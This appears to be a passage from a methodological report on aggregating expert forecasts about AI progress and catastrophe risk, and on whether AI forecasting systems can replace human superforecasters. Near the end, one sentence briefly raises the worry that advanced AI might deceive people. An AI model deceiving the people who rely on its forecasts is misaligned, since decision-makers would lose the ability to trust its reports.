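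*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean because someone may believe that one of two forecasters is roughly right without knowing which. If each is equally likely to be right, the probability of catastrophe is halfway between their forecasts. The arithmetic mean also limits how far one person can pull the result down. The most extreme sceptic gave 0.0001%. The arithmetic mean of that and 20% is still 10%, but the geometric mean of odds is 0.05%, so with the geometric mean a single very confident sceptic could almost veto the precaution.

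Another objection to the geometric mean of odds is that its results may not add up to 100% when a question has several possible answers. Suppose three experts forecast three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of odds gives every outcome 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. The foundation would meet this problem if it asked about slow, moderate and rapid progress. It could rescale the answers to add up to 100%, but then the figure for rapid progress would depend on whether the survey had also asked about the other two.

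*My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default. In the two large tests it cites, this method beat the arithmetic mean and the median. The recommendation applies to forecasters who have each considered all the evidence they can find. For forecasts that start from incompatible assumptions, it recommends the arithmetic mean. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* simulated experts who watched the same evidence build up but stopped watching at different times. Averaging the log odds, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of odds, worked better in this simulation because the experts who had seen more evidence tended to give more extreme probabilities.

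The two sides in 2023 seem to have had incompatible assumptions, since they still disagreed about where to start after eight weeks of argument. The arithmetic mean therefore seems the better choice for a decision about catastrophe, though this is a judgement, and the truth could lie somewhere between the two forecasts.

The foundation doesn't have to give each side an even chance of being right. If the concerned group's view deserves a weight of w, the pooled probability exceeds 2% when

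20% × w + 0.12% × (1 − w) > 2%

which means when w is above about 9.5%. So the foundation should pay for the precaution unless it is more than 90% confident in the sceptics. It may find this easier to answer than the question of which side is right.

### When to publish the groups separately

A single pooled figure would hide all of this. The foundation should publish the groups' forecasts separately whenever they fall on opposite sides of the threshold or remain far apart after each group has heard the other's reasons. It can also give a pooled figure if it states the pooling rule and the weights. For benchmark scores, where the groups usually differ by a few points, one figure with a range is enough.

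Separate figures for each group are particularly important when the panel reports a median. In the 2023 project, the highest final forecast among the sceptics was 2%, and the lowest among the concerned participants was 2.4%. If all 22 people gave a final forecast, the median of the whole panel was 2.2%, halfway between those two figures. Adding two more sceptics would have lowered the median to 2% or less without anyone changing their opinion, so the median is weak evidence about AI.

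*My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* also suggests reporting the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles and the number of forecasts. The exact wording of the question should appear next to these figures, to avoid a mistake like the one in *Introducing LEAP*.

### Medians, trimming and extremising

The median has a strong advantage within a group because one careless answer can't move it far. If five people give an event probabilities of 1%, 2%, 2%, 3% and 40%, the arithmetic mean is 9.6% and the median is 2%. Trimming, which drops the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging the rest, gives 2.3%.

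But the person who said 40% may know something the others don't. In the discussion of *Average probabilities, not log odds*, one commenter imagined nine people who give tiny odds of winning a lottery and a tenth who says one in ten. The tenth is plainly wrong. Another commenter imagined asking for the chance of catching a virus that contains a particular genetic sequence. Nine people estimate the odds from the length of the sequence, while the tenth looks it up and finds it in every known variant of the COVID-19 virus. The numbers are the same in both cases, so only the tenth person's reasons show whether to ignore that forecast. An AI company employee who has tested an unreleased model could look like a careless forecaster, so the organisers should read the reasons behind an outlier before trimming it.

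Averaging can also produce forecasts that aren't extreme enough. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with two experts who both start at 50% and move to 67% after seeing some evidence. If they saw the same evidence, the right pooled forecast is 67%, but if they saw different evidence, it can be higher. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, with every value equally likely, and each expert has seen a different flip land heads. Each should give 67% for heads on the next flip, but someone who knows about both flips should give 75%. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, argue that weighted averages in general don't behave as if they combine the forecasters' information, whether the forecasts are of probabilities or other quantities.

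The usual remedy for probabilities is extremising, which moves the pooled forecast p away from 50%:

extremised forecast = pᵃ/[pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ]

With a = 1.5, a forecast of 70% becomes 78%. Atanasov and colleagues tried this on a prediction market of elite forecasters. With a = 1.32, which had worked best in the previous season, the average Brier score improved from 0.173 to 0.161 on the 0-to-2 scale. The best value in hindsight would have lowered it only to 0.158.

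Panels that share their reasoning need less extremising. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* reports that the average forecast of a team of superforecasters often needs little or no extremising, because the members' forecasts have already converged. The need for extremising was also lower among forecasters who rated their own expertise higher.

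Extremising would have made the forecast on the Olympiad question less accurate. With a = 1.5, the average forecast falls from 5.45% to 1.4%, and its Brier score rises from 0.894 to 0.973. On catastrophe, the same formula lowers the pooled forecast from 1.7% to 0.23% without any new evidence that the risk is lower. A foundation should extremise only if its panel has a record of being underconfident on similar questions, and it shouldn't extremise forecasts of catastrophe at all.

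### Weighting people by past accuracy

Choosing accurate people matters more than combining their forecasts cleverly. Atanasov and colleagues compared a simple average with an algorithm that favoured recent forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records and moved the result closer to 0% or 100%. The figures are average Brier scores on 136 questions, on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Crowd | Simple average | Full algorithm |
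|---|---|---|
| 430 ordinary forecasters | 0.228 | 0.203 |
| 139 elite forecasters | 0.166 | 0.156 |

The simple average of the elite forecasters' predictions beat the algorithm's best result with the larger crowd. Part of that advantage may come from the elite forecasters' teamwork rather than their selection. Even two of the elite teams, with 24 to 28 people between them, averaged 0.176, so a panel of about that size loses little accuracy compared with one several times larger.

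The algorithm gave the most accurate elite forecaster about 13 times the weight of the median one. The 346 questions resolved in the three earlier seasons provided enough data to support such unequal weights. Weighting an AI panel this unequally after ten resolved questions would mostly reward luck.

Even a long record is a limited guide to how well an individual will forecast in future. Among forecasters outside the elite group, the correlation between rankings in one season and the next was 0.38. Someone at the 90th percentile in the first season would therefore be expected to finish near the 65th in the second (50 + 0.38 × 40). People who had already spent a season in the elite teams did better than those who had just qualified, so it is worth waiting for a second good season before choosing someone.

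### Running the panel

The foundation can begin by giving every candidate, including well-known AI researchers and superforecasters, the same 20 to 40 short questions about AI, all resolving within a few months. The questions should cover prices, laws and product releases as well as benchmarks, and should include some on which forecasters are likely to expect too much. Because the set is so small, the foundation should use the results to drop the people who do badly rather than to appoint the top scorer.

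The generalists then need a briefing on the technology. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* (Zellner, Abbas and colleagues, 2021) describes research in which teaching people to gather and analyse background information improved their forecasts more than teaching statistical techniques alone. That evidence isn't about AI, but superforecasters already know the techniques and lack the background. A good briefing explains how developers train and test models and gives the latest value of each quantity, with its date and past trend. An out-of-date starting figure caused about half of the AI Digest respondents' error in forecasting revenue. Everyone on the panel should receive the same briefing, which should contain no forecasts and be checked by someone from each side.

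Each person then forecasts in private and writes down their main reasons. For very unlikely events, it helps to accept answers such as "1 in 5,000", because whole percentages can't accurately record the difference between 0.02% and 0.9%. The organisers then circulate the reasons without names or forecasts, give the groups time to question each other, and ask everyone to forecast again. They should keep both sets of forecasts. If the second set is closer together, the written reasons should show which argument changed people's minds. If they don't, the panel may only have drifted towards the middle.

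Before the first round, the organisers should use a written rule to record every group each person belongs to. Some people will belong to two, such as a superforecaster who works on AI safety. The published results should show whether moving these people from one group to the other changes the conclusion.

Forecasters who compete to be the most accurate have an incentive to hide their true opinion, because an unusual forecast is more likely to finish first. But Zellner and colleagues write that competition also leads people to emphasise what only they know, which makes their errors less alike and can improve the pooled forecast. A foundation that also wants honest individual forecasts should pay everyone for their time and add a bonus based on each person's score rather than their rank.

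The scoring rule can create a similar problem. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) gives the example of an event that has a 60% chance of happening in the first half of a question's life and no chance afterwards. The platform averages each person's Brier score over the days the question is open, and the question closes as soon as the event happens. If a forecaster says x in the first half and 0 in the second, the expected score is

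0.6 × (1 − x)² + 0.4 × x²/2

A forecaster who believes an event has a 60% chance and says so has an expected score of 0.168. Saying 75% instead improves the expected score to 0.15 (lower is better). When the event doesn't happen, the average includes easy days at 0%, which reduces the penalty for exaggerating. The foundation can avoid rewarding exaggeration by scoring the forecasts that everyone submits on one fixed date.

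As questions resolve, the organisers can move the groups' weights away from equality, but slowly. One way is to treat the equal weights as if they rested on 30 earlier questions. If ten questions have resolved and suggest a weight of 0.77 for group A, the new weight is

(10 × 0.77 + 30 × 0.5)/40 = 0.57

The figure of 30 is a judgement about how much evidence to require, and the organisers should choose it before they see any scores.

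### Whom to invite for each type of question

The table gives a suggested makeup for a panel of 24. The results for two elite teams give some support for this size. The number of forecasters in each row is a judgement, because the studies of AI forecasts compared existing groups and did not test different mixes of forecasters.

| Type of question | Superforecasters | AI safety forecasters | Other AI domain experts | Other specialists |
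|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks within two years | 6 | 9 | 9 | None |
| Policy and adoption | 10 | 4 | 5 | 5, from politics, law and business |
| Incidents | 9 | 4 | 4 | 7, from security, biology and accident reporting |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 4, from biosecurity and disaster research |

The evidence for favouring specialists on benchmark questions is the experts' better record in the 2022 tournament and the AI Digest respondents' close forecasts on several benchmarks. Giving AI safety forecasters as many seats as other AI experts is a judgement, since nobody has compared the two groups. The pooled forecast should always appear beside a simple trend extrapolation, which the tournament's median forecast failed to beat. An AI system's forecast can be added in the same way.

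For questions about policy and adoption, the case for including more generalists is mostly indirect. It is based on superforecasters' records in world politics and on the errors AI Digest's respondents made about public concern and company revenue. Superforecasters didn't answer those two questions and might have done just as badly.

For questions about incidents, the best evidence is that the superforecasters forecast the laboratory trial with novices better than the virologists did, but that was only one trial. Reserving seats for people who know about accident reporting is a judgement. These questions usually resolve on what companies or governments disclose, and people who know how often incidents go undisclosed have an advantage that AI researchers and superforecasters probably lack.

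There is no evidence about who forecasts catastrophe accurately. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments fit existential risk badly, because feedback on accuracy is slow and short-run events that can stand in for the long-run outcome are hard to find. The panel therefore has equal numbers of superforecasters and AI safety forecasters, to avoid prejudging which group forecasts better and to make each group large enough for a meaningful median.

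### How mixed panels fail

A mixed panel needs enough people from each group for both to influence the forecast. Two specialists on a panel with 18 generalists can hardly affect the median, whatever they know. The clearest sign of this problem is that removing the specialists leaves the result unchanged. Another is that nobody else's written reasons mention their arguments. Pooling forecasts within each group first, then combining the groups with fixed weights, gives the specialists more influence. But two people are still too few to represent a field, so the better remedy is to recruit more specialists.

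Shared reading is harder to detect. Zellner and colleagues name common sources of information and similar education among the biggest difficulties in combining forecasts. The problem affects superforecasters who all start from the same trend line as well as AI safety forecasters who follow the same newsletters. Organisers can ask everyone to list their sources. They can also compare the disagreement between forecasters with each forecaster's own uncertainty. Murphy and colleagues found that the two contributed about equally to the variation among LEAP's experts, which organisers can use as a benchmark. If disagreement accounts for only a tenth of the variation on a new panel, and the question isn't an easy one, the members are probably relying on the same material.

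A panel's average forecast can change when people drop out, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose ten specialists give an event 10% and ten generalists give it 1%, for an average of 5.5%. If six specialists leave before the next round, the average falls to 3.6%. Specialists may be especially likely to leave, because they have demanding jobs and less interest in routine forecasting. The organisers should report changes only among people who answered in both rounds, and check whether those who left had started with different forecasts from those who stayed. Shorter surveys and proper pay for specialists should reduce dropout.

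A famous forecast can also bias the whole panel towards it. After *AI 2027* appeared, anyone asked when AI would automate coding was likely to have 2027 in mind, whether or not they agreed with it. If many first-round answers match or fall close to a published number, the organisers should suspect anchoring. They can test for it by showing the published forecast to a random half of the panel before the first round and to the other half only afterwards. If the two halves' first-round medians clearly differ, the foundation should use the first-round answers from the half that hadn't yet seen the forecast.

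## Using AI systems as generalist forecasters

A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. FutureSearch's AI system produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars. The best AI systems now do about as well as skilled humans on general questions, though nearly all the evidence comes from questions that resolved within months. The foundation may therefore wonder whether its panel still needs human generalists.

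### The ForecastBench result

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasters. In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system came from Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind.

In each round, software generates half of the questions, called dataset questions, from sources such as stock prices and Wikipedia. The other half, called market questions, come from platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and Cassi's system then became the first AI system to rank above them on market questions. The institute considers this significant because market questions often require judgement about one-off events.

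However, the humans and the machines answered different questions. Thirty-nine superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* notes that they share no questions with the newest models. Ordinary Brier scores would favour whoever had the easier set, so the institute adjusts them for difficulty. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's code and data, explains the method for market questions:

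adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − Brier score of the market price

The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on the 57 market questions that have resolved, and the market scored 0.1003 (lower is better). The superforecasters' adjusted score is the difference, −0.0173.

| Market questions | Adjusted score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi's system | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 |
| Superforecasters' median | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 |

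Each interval contains the other's score, so the data can't show which is better. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate on the whole benchmark, a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear by chance about 41% of the time. For the xAI and Google DeepMind systems, the figure is about 15%. These results are compatible with equal accuracy but don't prove it.

The adjustment works only if a forecaster's lead over the market doesn't depend on how hard the questions are. Dominus found that it does depend on difficulty, with the average forecaster doing best against the market when the price is close to 50%. But correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions changes their score by only 0.0006. The small sample is a bigger weakness, since those 57 market questions count as much toward their overall score as the 521 dataset questions.

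The leaderboard shows these results on a 0-to-100 scale called the Brier Index, where higher is better. The superforecasters' figure for market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts were two years old. The scale depends on the average difficulty of all the questions, which had become harder, so figures from different dates are not comparable.

### Good Judgment's objections

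Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but its *Not So Fast* raises a serious objection. It argues that the human baseline is a snapshot of people who worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and update often. The institute itself warns that its comparison becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

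As a reader of an earlier post by the Forecasting Research Institute pointed out, the baseline also favours the humans by comparing a single AI model with the median of a crowd. That median is usually more accurate than any one member's forecast. This disadvantage is smaller for Cassi's system, which combines forecasts from several models.

Good Judgment also criticizes the questions. One market question was whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo, and another was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports and climate databases help with these questions, which are not much like the unfamiliar problems with little data that clients bring to Good Judgment.

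A third objection is that AI systems may just copy market prices. Forecasters on ForecastBench see a market price from ten days before the deadline, and GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given. But the superforecasters saw prices too, and some used them. Dominus calculates that someone who copied the displayed price would score 70.9 on the Brier Index, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi's system, so copying that price can't explain all of Cassi's result.

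The wider results are less favourable to AI. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price they saw. A few entries will beat the market by luck, so Dominus corrected for the number of entries, and after that correction none did significantly better. Cassi's system does significantly better only if it is the sole AI entry considered. Dominus defends considering it alone because the institute had already singled it out, but this is a weak defence because the institute chose it for topping the same leaderboard.

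Most of the foundation's questions won't have a market price, so how well AI systems forecast without one matters a great deal. The institute's own basic models, which lack search tools, scored 68.1 when they saw the price and 51.5 when they didn't, compared with 50 for always answering 50%. Without a price, a system that can search should do better than these models, but its ForecastBench score doesn't show how much better.

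Finally, Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market and relied heavily on market trackers. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. The test is a useful warning about AI systems that follow the crowd, but it covers only one system and one subject.

### Professionals against bots

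Metaculus avoids relying on an old human baseline by giving current human forecasters and AI systems the same questions. In the spring 2026 contest, ten of its Pro Forecasters answered 99 questions. Metaculus chooses Pros for their records on the site and their clear reasoning. They had three days for each question and could discuss the questions. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on other questions, so luck on the shared questions couldn't affect which bots it chose. It hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots and combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

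The score for each question is

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / Pros' probability for it)

Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The bots would score −20 if they gave a 57% chance to something that happened and the Pros gave it 70%.

| Contest | Bots' average score against Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
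| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. The 0.26-point lead is tiny, and a gap at least that large would appear about 93.5% of the time if the two teams were equally good (p = 0.935). The interval in the last row, calculated from that p-value, includes a true lead of about six points for either team, so the contest doesn't prove the teams are equally good. When Wilson ranked everyone individually, the Pros also took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring.

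These contests address two of Good Judgment's objections, because the humans were current and could discuss the questions. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus's finding that the Pros led "by a large margin", but the spring and summer results, which Metaculus published later, do not support that finding. The change also came sooner than Metaculus (2026) projected in February, when it thought AI systems could pass the Pros by mid-2027.

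In September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours. The result is weaker evidence than the contests with the Pros, because the human entrants weren't necessarily the best available. The cup also gives the most points to whoever stays closest to the right answer for longest, which favors software that can update constantly. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches.

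### How an AI system makes a forecast

Most AI forecasters are ordinary large language models inside a scaffold, a program that takes the model through a research process. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes the experience as like using any other AI, only slower and more expensive. A typical system works in four steps:

1. It breaks the question into smaller ones, searches for news and data, and discards what is old or irrelevant.
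2. One or more models read the material and forecast several times.
3. The system pools the forecasts, for example by taking the median. Cassi's system has another model examine the reasoning and produce the final forecast.
4. Some systems then recalibrate the result, using their record on resolved questions to correct a regular error.

A common way to recalibrate starts from the log odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], of the forecast p:

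new log odds = a + b × old log odds

The developer chooses a and b to fit past results. If a system has tended to give events too high a probability, a might be −0.5 and b 1, which turns a forecast of 30% into 21%. Extremising is the case where a is 0 and b is above 1.

Metaculus's own bots are much simpler. Each searches the news and forecasts five times from a prompt of about 30 lines. The prompt contains questions about how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how the answer could turn out to be no or yes. It also contains a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time".

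Favouring the status quo is good advice for most questions, and about two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions in the spring contest resolved no. But in 2023 the sceptics and the concerned participants disagreed about whether it applies to AI. On questions about AI benchmarks, giving more weight to the status quo would have made the 2022 tournament's forecasts even worse. Recalibration on general questions can introduce the same mistake, so the foundation should ask for the prompt, the forecast before recalibration and the final forecast.

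### What it could do for an AI safety panel

AI systems are most obviously useful for finding base rates. De Neufville says a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour. Preseen's system read official results in Amharic to answer one question about an Ethiopian election. A similar system could search safety regulators' records in many countries to find out how often a serious accident led to new rules within two years. Its list of cases would be useful even to panellists who ignored its forecast, provided someone checked a sample of the sources.

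AI systems also make it cheap to ask many conditional questions. Four possible warning signs, each of which may or may not appear, can combine in 16 ways. At an assumed $5 per forecast, estimating the risk of catastrophe for every combination would cost $80, and repeating this weekly for a year would cost about $4,200. Most of these estimates could never be scored, because only one combination will happen. But organisers could use them to choose which few questions to ask human forecasters.

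They should check that the answers fit together. Suppose a system gives a catastrophe a 1% chance overall, a warning sign a 20% chance, and the catastrophe a 4% chance with the warning and 1% without it. The last three figures imply an overall risk of

0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.6%

So one of the four answers must be wrong. De Neufville lists misapplying probability as one of AI forecasters' remaining flaws, along with overconfidence and missing connections.

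The greatest benefit of AI forecasters may be frequent updates. Within months, a result from OpenAI's o3 had made most of the virology study's forecasts out of date. A foundation with an AI forecaster could have rerun every question the day that result appeared, then asked its human panel to reconsider the questions whose forecasts changed most.

### What nobody has tested

AI forecasters have no track record on questions that take years to resolve, because good ones haven't existed long enough. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks human judgement still has an edge on these questions, but nobody can check that yet. Superforecasters have little track record on them either, so the lack of evidence is a reason to distrust both.

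There also appears to be no published contest between AI systems and top generalists on AI questions alone. AI was one of 17 categories in Metaculus's spring contest, and the overall scores combine them all. The AI questions included whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March and whether the US government would list Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which are closer to business and politics than to dangerous capabilities. If ten of the 99 shared questions had been about AI, their average score would have been uncertain by about 11 points either way. Reliably detecting a five-point gap would take about 100 independent AI questions, if scores varied as much as they did in spring.

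The timing of ForecastBench parity is weak evidence about how accurately people forecast AI. A LEAP survey published in February 2026 asked when AI would beat the benchmark's superforecaster score. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports median answers of 2028 from superforecasters, 2030 from experts and 2033 from the public. Parity is not a win, but it came early enough to suggest that all three medians were too late and that the superforecasters' was closest. Several superforecasters had also warned that an AI win on this benchmark would mean little.

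Forecasts from different AI systems may not be independent. The ten best-placed outside developers who answered Metaculus's spring survey all used recent versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, and nine used the same version. If ten systems' errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging their forecasts reduces the error variance by only 18% compared with using one system. In the summer contest, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, far worse than the ten best, so choosing good systems matters more than adding extra ones.

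Human panellists who use the same AI models for research will also share some of those models' mistakes. The organisers should collect the panellists' first forecasts before showing them the AI's forecasts, and ask which AI tools they used.

It is also unclear whether decision-makers will act on an AI's forecast. AI systems can explain their reasoning at any length, which should help, but an official may reasonably hesitate to rely on an OpenAI model's estimate of the chance that OpenAI's models will cause an accident. Using models from several companies reduces this problem. It does not address the worry that advanced AI might deceive people, because the forecasts would still come from the kind of system in doubt.

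For short questions about policy, business and world events, the foundation could replace most of its superforecasters with two or three good AI systems and keep a few people to check the systems' sources and logic. It should first put the systems through the same qualifying round as the human candidates, using questions whose answers nobody knows yet, because the answers to old questions may be in a model's training data. For questions about catastrophes and others that take years to resolve, it should keep its human generalists and publish the AI forecasts on a separate line.
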